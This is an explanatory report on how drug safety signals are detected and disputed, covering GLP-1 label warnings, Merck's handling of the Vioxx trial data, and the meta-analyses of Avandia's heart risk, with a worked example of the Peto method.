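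Large databases can also help to clear a drug of suspicion. The labels of three GLP-1 weight-loss drugs carried a warning about suicidal thoughts, which are common enough in the general population that individual reports are weak evidence that a drug caused them. The FDA asked for the warning's removal in January 2026 (FDA, 2026). An analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients had found no increased risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s*. The Medical Letter reported that a Sentinel study of 2,243,138 people starting GLP-1 drugs or SGLT2 inhibitors had also found no increased risk of intentional self-harm.

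### The eye warning on GLP-1 drugs

Ozempic had been on the American market since 2017 when Rizzo's paper appeared in 2024. The FDA began to look into NAION after that, according to CBS News' *GLP-1 drugs, popular for weight loss, get FDA warning*. The agency then listed NAION as one of more than 30 potential signals for October to December 2024 in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* (2025). As of 6 March 2025, it was still "evaluating the need for regulatory action".

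The EMA began its own review on 17 January 2025 and finished in June. It recommended listing NAION as a very rare side effect of semaglutide. *TGA issues GLP-1 RA class-wide safety update* (Attwooll, 2026) reported that on 23 July 2026 the Australian regulator extended a warning to every GLP-1 drug sold there. On 9 November 2026 the FDA required the labels of all GLP-1 drugs to warn of a "potential increased risk" (FDA, 2026). This was a little over 22 months after the end of 2024, when the signal was on the FDA's list.

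The FDA acted without settling whether the drugs cause NAION. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) notes that animal studies had not revealed a mechanism. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, maintains that the data do not establish cause and effect. The evidence for a small increase in risk with semaglutide is fairly good, since several studies with different weaknesses point the same way. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the class. In the FAERS analysis only semaglutide stood out, and Eli Lilly, which makes Mounjaro and Zepbound, pointed out that the FDA had cited no findings specific to its drugs. But Patorno and colleagues expected any effect to come from the way all GLP-1 drugs work. A warning is a proportionate response to that uncertainty, because patients can keep taking the drug and learn to get help quickly if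 their sight changes. Rizzo believes the risk is real but does not discourage patients from taking the drugs.

### What evidence preceded European withdrawals

Historically, drugs were often withdrawn on evidence no stronger than a warning would require. In their largest review, Onakpoya and colleagues found that the supporting evidence for 72% of the 462 withdrawn products was anecdotal reports. Among the 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths, they found only eight withdrawals based on randomised comparisons.

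McNaughton and colleagues examined the 19 drugs that were withdrawn from the whole EU market for safety reasons between 2002 and 2011, including Vioxx, Avandia and Mediator. They searched regulators' documents and the medical literature for evidence of the harm that led to each withdrawal.

| Type of evidence | Drugs, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Case reports | 18 |
| Randomised trials | 12 |
| Meta-analyses | 5 |
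| Cohort studies | 4 |
| Case-control studies, which compare past drug use in people with and without the illness | 4 |

Ximelagatran, a blood thinner, was the exception to the case reports, because its danger to the liver emerged in a randomised trial. McNaughton and colleagues concluded that the evidence behind withdrawals had improved. They are probably right, since in an earlier study of 11 products withdrawn from 1999 to 2001, trials supported only two of the decisions. But their table does not show which evidence persuaded the regulators. They included papers published up to a year after a withdrawal and counted only studies with statistically significant results, so any that found no harm are missing.

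The kind of harm may explain part of the shift. Nine of the 19 withdrawals were mainly for heart and circulatory problems, for which case reports are the weakest evidence. By June 2012, the European database held 10,834 reports of heart disorders with Avandia, compared with eight reports of hepatitis and six of liver failure with sitaxentan. The Avandia count includes reports from after the drug's suspension and reports of heart failure, a risk that was not in dispute. Even thousands of such reports could not establish whether Avandia caused heart attacks, a question that required trial data, most of which belonged to GlaxoSmithKline.

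## Getting the trial data from the company

Merck controlled the trial evidence on Vioxx, just as GlaxoSmithKline controlled most of the evidence on Avandia. Outside researchers later gathered the randomised trials of Vioxx for arthritis and back pain and found 18 with usable heart data, all sponsored by Merck. Merck had the full records, while the FDA had what Merck sent it and doctors had what the journals printed, which at first was very little. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the data behind the drug's approval did not reach peer-reviewed journals until November 2000, about a year and a half after Vioxx went on sale.

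### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

The largest of the 18 trials was VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, at 301 centres, to 50 mg of Vioxx a day or to naproxen, and followed them for a median of nine months. They excluded people who had recently had a heart attack or whose doctor thought they needed aspirin. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported in November 2000 that ulcers, bleeding and similar events were about half as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, at 2.1 versus 4.5 per 100 patient-years.

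Heart attacks, however, were more common on Vioxx. The paper gave percentages but no counts, reporting that 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a reduction in risk with naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. The same result can be expressed as a relative risk of more than four for Vioxx. Both versions are arithmetically correct, but the first suggests that naproxen protects the heart and the second that Vioxx damages it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which was true.

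The idea that naproxen was protective had some biological basis. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, use an enzyme called COX-1 to make thromboxane, which helps them clump together. Naproxen blocks COX-1, as aspirin does, while Vioxx was designed to block only the related enzyme COX-2. The trial's designers had foreseen that patients on naproxen might have fewer clots, so they had independent committees, unaware of who took which drug, rule on the cardiovascular events for a future meta-analysis. They did not plan a separate analysis of those events in VIGOR itself.

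There was also a biological reason to think Vioxx was harmful. COX-2 helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which widens the vessels and counteracts clotting. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a study sponsored by Merck in 1996–97, in which Vioxx cut the traces of prostacyclin in healthy volunteers' urine by about half. The paper reports that, at Merck's request, the study's academic authors replaced a statement that Vioxx decreased the body's production of prostacyclin with one that COX-2 "may play a role" in it. When the VIGOR result circulated inside Merck before publication, the company's chief scientist, Edward Scolnick, emailed colleagues that the heart risk was "mechanism based as we worried it was".

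In a published response to BMJ's *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, wrote that the prostacyclin study had appeared in print before Vioxx went on sale, that Merck had included it in its FDA application, and that the company had set up the independent committees because its outside advisers recommended them. The critics replied that the application left out the outside authors' main conclusion, that COX-2 has a major role in making prostacyclin in blood vessels. According to Mayer, the article's four authors had all consulted for plaintiffs' lawyers, and Krumholz had acknowledged that he and his assistants would be paid roughly $300,000.

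The size of the difference is a better test of the naproxen explanation than the biology. If Vioxx were harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks to produce the published result. In 2004 a team from Berne and Bristol combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of only 14% (relative risk 0.86, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). With that much protection, a harmless Vioxx would have shown a relative risk of 1/0.86, or 1.16, compared with naproxen. Even the strongest protection in that interval would have raised the figure only to 1.33, which is below the lower end of VIGOR's confidence interval, 1.68, when every heart attack is included.

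Observational studies of naproxen can suffer from confounding, but the team included the studies that Merck funded, which found more protection than the others. Naproxen probably explains a small part of the VIGOR result at most. Nobody could have shown this when the trial came out, because ten of the 11 studies appeared in 2002 or later. Settling the question in 2000 meant looking at data from trials of Vioxx against placebo, which Merck had.

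### The heart attacks missing from the paper

The published account of VIGOR was also incomplete. In late 2005 the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the paper, saw a Merck memorandum of 5 July 2000 that lawyers had obtained by subpoena. Their *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that three more patients, all on Vioxx, had had heart attacks. At least two of the VIGOR paper's authors knew this at least two weeks before they submitted their first revision, and four and a half months before publication. Adding the three cases raises the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00.

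The three missing heart attacks only slightly changed a result that was already alarming, but they mattered more to the paper's claim about who was at risk. The paper reported that 4% of the participants had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for aspirin, and that these patients accounted for 38% of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, it found no significant difference between the drugs. A doctor could easily conclude that Vioxx was safe for patients with healthy hearts. But all three missing heart attacks were among the patients without that history, and including them raised the group's relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00.

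Strictly, the claim would still have been true after the correction, since the new confidence interval (0.91 to 12.78) included 1. Curfman and colleagues nevertheless called it misleading to conclude that the two groups of patients differed in risk. They were right, because with so few events, a tripled rate that narrowly misses significance is no reason to think a group is safe.

Merck argued in its defence that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the VIGOR investigators, made the same case in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the board that monitored the trial had chosen different cut-off dates for stomach and cardiovascular events, and that changing such rules afterwards goes against a basic principle of clinical research. He considered a fourfold and a fivefold risk essentially the same. The editors had also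 found that someone deleted cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission, but Schnitzer said the deleted table had been empty. He was also lead investigator for NicOx, which had recently signed a technology deal with Merck.

A cut-off date protects well against stopping the count at a convenient moment, but it works poorly when benefits and harms have different dates. The authors could still have mentioned the later cases in the text. Schnitzer also said that the investigators outside Merck did not learn of the extra heart attacks until six months after publication. If so, most of the doctors named on the paper had not seen all of its data when it was published.

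The FDA had the full count of heart attacks, which Merck had supplied before the paper appeared. The agency posted it online in February 2001, ahead of a meeting of its outside advisers. Mayer argued that the journal's editors had therefore known of the cases for years. The editors had seen the FDA's figures in 2001 but had assumed that the heart attacks came too late for the authors to include. Berman (2021) criticizes the journal more strongly, arguing that the paper did not merit publication and that a careful editor should have noticed its defects. Merck reportedly bought 900,000 reprints of the paper to promote the drug.

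In their reply to Mayer, the critics also accused Merck of removing 21 diagnoses, including heart failure, from the list that the independent committees were to rule on. They said the company did this in December 1999, a week after the safety board told it to analyse VIGOR's cardiovascular events, and dated the change to October. The critics had worked for plaintiffs, and Mayer's earlier letter does not address the accusation. He had written only that the committees did review the cardiovascular events in VIGOR.

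Like VIGOR, the later ADVANTAGE trial had academic authors who depended on Merck for the data. It compared Vioxx with naproxen in 5,586 patients. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how the published ADVANTAGE paper left out the deaths of some participants. The trial's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft and sent it to him for editing. Asked about one disputed death, he said he had gone with "the cardiovascular data that was presented to me".

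Lisse's experience seems to have been common. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* covers a study of about 250 court documents. The researchers found that 16 of 20 early papers on Vioxx had an academic as lead author, although internal documents listed a Merck employee as author of the first draft. A lawyer for Merck replied that the academics had helped draft and review the papers.

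### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared 25 mg of Vioxx a day with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. Protocol 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment, and protocol 091 enrolled 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 091 showed no benefit, so Merck stopped a third trial, protocol 126, in March 2001 and never published its details.

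In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal compared Merck's internal analyses of deaths in trials 078 and 091 with what the company told the FDA and what the journals published. The table gives combined figures for the two trials.

| Account of the deaths | On Vioxx | On placebo | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.99 (1.55–5.77) |
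| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.72 (0.95–3.11) |
| Journal papers of 2004 and 2005, deaths during treatment or soon after | 33 of 1,071 | 17 of 1,078 | 1.95 (1.10–3.49) |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 | 2.13 (1.36–3.33) |

The first and last ratios are hazard ratios from the original analyses. The middle two are relative risks, calculated from the counts in the same way as for the invented painkiller earlier.

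The accounts differ mainly because they count deaths over different periods. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count every death among the patients assigned to a drug, including deaths after a patient stops taking it. In an on-treatment analysis, they count only deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards. Merck's statistician used intention-to-treat in April. In July, for protocol 078, Merck reported to the FDA only the deaths during treatment and the 14 days after it, and the count on Vioxx fell from 21 to 15 while the placebo count stayed at nine. For protocol 091, the company instead included deaths from the three months after the trial ended, which added one on Vioxx and five on placebo. Both choices made the difference in deaths between Vioxx and placebo look smaller, and together they took it from clearly statistically significant to not quite significant.

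Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge that on-treatment analysis can more easily detect a harm that occurs only while patients take the drug. But it misses harms that persist afterwards, and it can mislead if patients stop the drug because it is making them ill. The plan for Merck's trials had called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and the company had already done one.

Even the partial figures worried the FDA. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety monitoring board and the hospitals' ethics boards knew about the excess deaths in 091, and whether they thought it ethical to continue 078. Merck replied that protocol 078 had no safety monitoring board. It had not informed the ethics boards because it did not believe there was a safety issue, and it described the gap in deaths as "small numeric differences" that were probably due to chance. Merck let 078 continue for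 about two years after its internal analysis of April 2001, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died.

The papers each listed deaths in the text without a statistical test and concluded that patients generally tolerated Vioxx well. The 2004 paper described its 11 deaths, nine of them on Vioxx, as "non-drug related". The 2005 paper also mentioned 22 deaths among patients who had stopped treatment, 17 of whom had been on Vioxx. A careful reader could have added up the deaths, but by the time the papers came out, Vioxx had left the market or was about to.

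Merck's lawyer said that the company had already rebutted these allegations in court and had later sent the FDA the revised mortality data, which it did in 2003, two years after the internal analysis. Bruce Psaty answered that the company had spread the figures over several heavily qualified reports, which hid the overall death rate. Richard Kronmal had been a paid expert for plaintiffs from 2005 to 2007 and had reanalysed Merck's data files for them. Psaty had not worked for either side, although he had testified to the Senate about Vioxx in 2004. The most damaging figure in their paper, the threefold death rate, came from Merck's statistician and so did not depend on Kronmal's judgement.

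### APPROVe and the trials Merck could have combined

APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), the trial that ended sales, also tested the drug for a use other than arthritis. It compared Vioxx with placebo over three years to see whether the drug could stop bowel polyps from coming back. In September 2004 Merck learned that patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo after 18 months of treatment, and it withdrew the drug within a week.

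Merck has always presented its withdrawal of Vioxx as a prompt response to new evidence, but its own analysis of the placebo-controlled Alzheimer's trials had found a significant difference in deaths three and a half years before APPROVe. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), company spokesman Michael Heinley called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". In ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*, Merck said APPROVe was the first placebo-controlled study in which it had "observed a difference". That statement can be accurate only if it refers to heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and leaves out deaths from all causes.

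Even for cardiovascular events, Merck could have combined its trials instead of waiting for one to give a clear result. Two groups later did this, adding the trials in the order the data came in. Joseph Ross and colleagues, whose pooled analysis was used above to date the Vioxx signal, had individual records from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants. The Berne and Bristol team used the 18 arthritis and back pain trials, with 25,273 patients, and relied on journals, conference reports and FDA files.

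| Data available by | Ross: Vioxx against placebo; death or an event caused by a clot | Berne and Bristol: Vioxx against placebo or another painkiller; heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | – |
| End of 2001 | – | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | – |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | No new heart attack data after 2001 |

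The estimates in the first column of results fall after 2000 because the early estimate was imprecise, not because the danger shrank. Its interval ranged from a slight benefit to nearly six times the risk. As more data came in, the estimate settled at about 1.4 and the interval narrowed until it clearly excluded 1.

The two analyses have different comparators because each group had to decide how to handle naproxen. Ross compared Vioxx with placebo, which has no effect on the heart, so the result measures the effect of Vioxx alone. But this comparison leaves out VIGOR, the trial with the most striking result. The Berne and Bristol team kept VIGOR by including trials against other painkillers, which gave them more heart attacks to analyze. About 24 of the 52 they had by the end of 2000 came from VIGOR. However, any protection from naproxen would inflate their estimate of the risk from Vioxx.

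Merck could fairly point out that the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.93 against naproxen but only 1.04 against placebo, the pattern expected if naproxen protected against heart attacks. However, the placebo comparisons included so few heart attacks that the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, and the difference between the comparators could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). Merck's researchers had published their own meta-analyses by early 2002 and found either no increase in risk or an increase only against naproxen. One, published in November 2001, covered 23 trials, including the two Alzheimer's studies, but Psaty and Kronmal point out that it did not report total deaths.

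The two groups also counted different outcomes. The Berne and Bristol team counted heart attacks, the event VIGOR had raised concern about, while Ross's group counted deaths from any cause along with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots. A broad outcome gives more events and so more statistical power, but if the drug affects only some of them, the others dilute the result. In the arthritis trials, strokes were about equally common with and without Vioxx (relative risk 1.02). When the Berne and Bristol team combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, their estimate dropped from 2.24 to 1.55, much closer to Ross's figures. The difference in outcomes probably explains most of the gap between the two columns.

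The estimated risk also depended on whether an external committee had reviewed the cardiovascular events. In trials with this review, Vioxx nearly quadrupled the rate of heart attacks (relative risk 3.88), while the other trials showed no increase (0.79). The team suspected that investigators had misclassified heart attacks when nobody checked their diagnoses.

Merck told ABC News that the pooled analysis used "unreliable methods and reached incorrect conclusions". Ross's work for plaintiffs is some reason for caution. The Berne and Bristol researchers, who had public Swiss funding and declared no conflicts of interest, dated the signal earlier than Ross did, to the end of 2000, when the p-value was 0.010. They did not need Merck's confidential records, because the safety data for most of the trials were in the FDA's files. The FDA shares responsibility for the delay, since it could have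 done the same calculation nearly four years before the withdrawal.

### GlaxoSmithKline's analyses of Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline combined the results of its Avandia trials while the drug was on sale. Cohen (2010) writes in *Rosiglitazone* that the World Health Organization noticed reports of heart problems in 2004 and alerted the company. An internal meta-analysis in September 2005 found a 29% increase in events caused by poor blood flow to the heart, which was not statistically significant. A second, in May 2006, found a 31% increase. GlaxoSmithKline gave its findings to the FDA and the EMA in 2006, and the European label soon mentioned them.

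GlaxoSmithKline behaved better than Merck in that it ran the obvious analysis and gave regulators the result. But most American doctors and patients learned of the risk only in May 2007, twenty months after the first internal analysis. Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School told Cohen that the results stayed out of public view because people accepted that trial data belonged to the company, even data on the safety of a drug on sale.

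Outsiders at first had little data on Avandia to work with. In 2001 Edwin Gale, a diabetes specialist at Bristol University, complained that GlaxoSmithKline's documentation on the drug cited five confidential files and 13 abstracts but only four papers, two of them clinical. New York State later sued the company over another drug, the antidepressant Paxil, for failing to disclose a possible risk of suicide among teenagers taking it. The settlement of June 2004 required GlaxoSmithKline to publish summaries of its clinical trials on a website, and Nissen used those summaries for his analysis of Avandia.

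The website did not contain all the trial data. In July 2010 the New York Times reported that the company, then called SmithKline Beecham, had secretly begun a trial comparing Avandia with its rival pioglitazone. The newspaper alleged that Avandia was no better than pioglitazone and showed signs of being riskier for the heart, and that the company neither posted the results nor sent them to regulators. According to an internal memo, the data "should not see the light of day to anyone outside of GSK". GlaxoSmithKline responded that lawyers seeking damages had disclosed the emails selectively, and that the study had not informed its views about heart attacks.

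The Senate Finance Committee had criticised the company in a report in February of that year. According to Cohen, the committee accused executives of concentrating on ways "to minimize or misrepresent" findings that Avandia might harm the heart. It cited a slide show in which the company acknowledged that RECORD, the long-term trial the EMA had requested when it approved the drug, would not provide enough data to test cardiovascular safety. It also cited internal documents showing that GlaxoSmithKline had rushed out interim results from RECORD to counter Nissen's analysis. In a 30-page response, the company said that it had published the interim results urgently to learn more about a possible risk to patients, and that the completed trial had met its main goal, with almost the same number of cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays in both groups.

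RECORD also showed how much can depend on seeing individual patients' records. The EMA usually worked from companies' summaries and accepted the trial's findings in 2009. The FDA requires the case reports as well, and one of its medical officers, Thomas Marciniak, read 549 of them. He found 70 serious problems, and by his count, four out of five made Avandia look safer than it was. In eight cases, all on Avandia, nobody had sent a possible event to the committee responsible for ruling on it. He estimated that about 15 more heart attacks on Avandia would have made the increase statistically significant. GlaxoSmithKline answered that an FDA inspection had found nothing that undermined the data's reliability.

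The error rate Marciniak found can't be applied to the whole trial, because only 100 of the 549 reports he read were a random sample and the rest were cases that had already caused disagreement. But nobody could have found these problems in a published summary. One patient's file ran to 1,438 pages, and the FDA did not have enough staff to read all the files.

### Disclosure duties since 2007

Since 1 October 2007, American law has required sponsors to register all but the earliest trials of new drugs and to submit the findings to a public database, as Psaty and Kronmal explain. Companies generally have a year after the end of a trial to post the results. Leading medical journals also expect registration before they will consider a trial for publication. By 2008 one of them, JAMA, also required an academic statistician to analyse the data for every randomised trial it published, but Marciniak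 pointed out that a statistician can work only with the data the company provides.

These rules would have helped with Vioxx, but only partly. Protocol 091 had finished by about the autumn of 2000, so its results would have been due a year later instead of appearing in a journal in 2004. Merck would also have had to post results from the unpublished protocol 126. But protocol 078, the largest of the Alzheimer's trials, was still under way, and the rules cover only the results of individual trials. Merck would not have had to post its combined analysis of deaths from April 2001, nor GlaxoSmithKline its meta-analyses of Avandia. Outsiders would have had to combine the results themselves once enough trials had ended.

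The rules also help only if companies follow them and someone checks. When Cohen wrote in 2010, companies had a poor record on a related duty, which was to carry out the studies that regulators request after approval. Silvio Garattini, who had sat on the EMA committee that approved Avandia, said that companies fulfilled about 30% of these commitments in the United States. The EMA had never published a comprehensive report on such commitments in Europe. Posting the results of a finished trial costs much less than running a new one, so compliance with the 2007 law may well be better. But outsiders cannot easily tell when a result is missing, and the missing trial may be the one needed to judge whether a suspected drug is safe.

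## Combining the trials in the dispute over Avandia

In 2007 no single trial of Avandia was large enough to show whether the drug caused heart attacks. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic therefore combined the results of 42 trials in a meta-analysis and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. Other researchers have since reanalysed those trials and added new ones. Nearly all also found somewhat more heart attacks on Avandia, but the difference was often small enough to be due to chance.

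### The 2007 meta-analysis

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, looked for randomised trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a comparison group not taking Avandia. They screened 116 trials and found 48 that qualified, but left out six in which no one had a heart attack or died from cardiovascular causes. Of the remaining 42, five came from the application for FDA approval and 35 from GlaxoSmithKline's website, including 26 that no journal had published. The other two were large recent trials. DREAM tested whether Avandia could prevent diabetes, and ADOPT compared it with the older diabetes drugs metformin and glyburide.

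There were 86 heart attacks among the 15,560 patients on Avandia and 72 among the 12,283 in the comparison groups, an odds ratio of 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98, p = 0.03). There were 39 deaths from cardiovascular causes in the Avandia group and 22 in the comparison groups. The odds ratio for these deaths, 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74), was just short of statistical significance.

These totals seem to contradict the odds ratio. On Avandia, 86 of 15,560 patients had a heart attack, a rate of 0.55%, slightly lower than the 0.59% in the comparison groups. This happened because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. Together, the smaller and shorter trials put more patients on Avandia than on the comparison treatments. ADOPT, which ran longer, leaving more time for heart attacks to occur, put twice as many patients on the comparison drugs. Adding up the columns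 therefore compares many patients who took Avandia for a short time with many who took other drugs for longer.

### The Peto method

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients only with others in the same trial and then combining the differences. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which statisticians often choose when events are rare. Two invented trials of a drug show how it works.

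| Invented trial | Patients on the drug | Patients on the comparison | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, six months | 1,000 | 500 | 6 (0.6%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| B, two years | 500 | 1,000 | 12 (2.4%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,500 | 18 (1.2%) | 18 (1.2%) |

In each trial, heart attacks are one and a half times as common on the drug, yet the totals are identical. For each trial, let $O$ be the observed number of heart attacks on the drug, $d$ the number in both groups together, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the sizes of the two groups, and $N$ the total number of patients. If the drug had no effect, the expected number of heart attacks on the drug, $E$, would be its share of the total. The variance, $V$, measures how far $O$ would stray from $E$ by chance:

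$$E=\frac{d\,n_1}{N},\qquad V=\frac{d\,(N-d)\,n_1 n_2}{N^2(N-1)}$$

The pooled odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum (O-E)}{\sum V}\right)$$

Trial A had eight heart attacks and two thirds of its patients on the drug, so $E$ is 5.33, $O-E$ is 0.67 and $V$ is 1.77. Trial B had 28 heart attacks and a third of its patients on the drug, so $E$ is 9.33, $O-E$ is 2.67 and $V$ is 6.11. The differences add up to 3.33 and the variances to 7.88. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.42, the logarithm of the pooled odds ratio, so the ratio is $e^{0.42}$, or 1.53. The standard error of the logarithm is $1/\sqrt{7.88}$, about 0.36, which gives a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.76 to 3.07.

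Working backwards from the published confidence interval with the same formulas shows how little evidence there was in the Avandia result. The variances must have added up to about 36 and the differences to about 13, which means that patients on Avandia had roughly 13 more heart attacks than expected. If two of their heart attacks had instead occurred in the comparison groups of the same trials, the p-value would have risen from 0.03 to about 0.07.

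Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that small changes in how the trials classified events could affect the odds ratios. They did not know how each trial had defined a heart attack. DREAM was the only trial that described any adjudication, in which independent reviewers decide whether an event counts. They had only summary counts, so they could not tell when a heart attack happened or whether the same patient later died. They called on GlaxoSmithKline to give its full data to an outside academic centre.

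### Trials without heart attacks

If nobody in a trial has a heart attack, $d$, $O$, $E$ and $V$ are all zero, and the trial adds nothing to the Peto calculation, however many patients it had. This makes some sense, because such a trial cannot show whether heart attacks are more common on one drug than on another. But it is evidence that heart attacks are rare on both, and leaving it out can make the absolute risk look larger.

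*Rosiglitazone: can meta-analysis accurately estimate excess cardiovascular risk given the available data?* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) found 54 eligible trials on GlaxoSmithKline's website. Sixteen of them, with 4,241 patients, had no heart attacks, and 31 had no deaths from cardiovascular causes.

A continuity correction lets an analysis include trials with no heart attacks by adding a small number, usually 0.5, to each count. This can distort the result when the groups differ in size. For example, if a trial has 1,000 patients on the drug, 500 on the comparison and no heart attacks in either group, the corrected odds ratio is (0.5/1000.5) divided by (0.5/500.5), or about 0.5, so the drug appears to halve the risk. A correction scaled to the size of each group gives an odds ratio of about 1. The smaller Avandia trials tended to have more patients on the drug than on the comparison,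 so adding 0.5 to each count could partly hide a real harm.

In August 2007 George Diamond of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues published a critique of Nissen and Wolski's meta-analysis. Using continuity corrections, they found lower odds ratios for heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, neither statistically significant. HealthDay's *Researchers fault recent meta analysis on rosiglitazone* reports that they also criticised Nissen and Wolski for leaving out relevant studies and for not testing how far the conclusion depended on the method.

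The first criticism was fair, but Friedrich and colleagues argued that Diamond's own methods are biased towards finding no effect when events are very rare. They tried several methods less prone to this bias and got results close to the Peto figure. When they also varied which trials they included, some p-values rose and others fell.

| Choice of trials and method | p-value, heart attack | p-value, cardiovascular death |
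|---|---|---|
| The original 42 trials, Peto odds ratio | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The same trials plus early results from RECORD, Peto odds ratio | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Only comparisons in which Avandia was the sole difference between groups, Peto odds ratio | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All 54 trials, including those without events, difference in absolute risk | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The third row addresses a weakness of the original analysis. Some trials compared Avandia with another diabetes drug, so either drug could have caused a difference in outcomes. The evidence of harm was stronger without those comparisons and weaker when every trial was included, though even then the estimate suggested harm.

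For heart attacks, the p-value only moved between 0.01 and 0.06. A switch from "significant" to "not significant" within that range is a small change in the evidence, but it gave both sides of the dispute a result to publicize. The result for cardiovascular deaths was much less stable, because adding one trial nearly eliminated the excess.

The results also depended on how heart attacks were counted. Sonal Singh and colleagues had combined four trials of at least a year and found a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attacks (p = 0.02). When Friedrich and colleagues counted events as Nissen and Wolski had, and used only adjudicated events from RECORD, the p-value rose to 0.07. Singh and Yoon Loke replied that the direction of the results mattered more than exact p-values. They also pointed out that a trial with no listed heart attacks may have failed to report them.

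### The RECORD trial

RECORD was the only completed large trial designed to test whether Avandia was safe for the heart. It enrolled 4,447 patients with type 2 diabetes who were taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, two older types of diabetes drug. Half added Avandia, and the other half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009) published the final results in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*.

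The trial was a non-inferiority trial, which aimed to show that Avandia was not worse than the other drugs by more than a set margin. The main outcome was death or a hospital stay from cardiovascular causes, and the margin was a hazard ratio of 1.20. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports a hazard ratio of 0.99 after an average of 5.5 years, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. Avandia met the criterion for non-inferiority because the upper limit of the interval was below 1.20.

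This result is weaker evidence about heart attacks than it seems, because hospital stays for other heart and circulatory problems made up much of the main outcome and could have diluted a rise in heart attacks. For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported, so RECORD could not rule out either.

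RECORD was also open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew who was taking Avandia. A committee that did not know judged the possible events, but only those that the trial's doctors recognised and sent in. If a doctor trusted Avandia and took a patient's chest pain for indigestion, the committee would never see the case.

Thomas Marciniak, the FDA medical officer who found 70 serious problems in the case reports, blamed this design for the bias he saw. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* quotes him calling it "completely inappropriate and biased". His strongest point was that four out of five problems favoured Avandia, whereas carelessness alone should have produced errors in both directions. But he knew which drug each patient had taken when he judged the files, so his reading could have been biased too.

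### New evidence in 2010

In *Rosiglitazone Revisited*, Nissen and Wolski (2010) updated their search to February 2010 and included RECORD, which gave them 56 trials. The odds ratio for heart attacks had fallen to 1.28 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), which was still just statistically significant. The odds ratio for cardiovascular deaths had fallen from 1.64 to 1.03, so there was no longer much sign of extra deaths. Nissen and Wolski still concluded that Avandia's risks outweighed its benefits, as Formulary Watch reported in *Rosiglitazone use increases odds of myocardial infarction, confirmed*.

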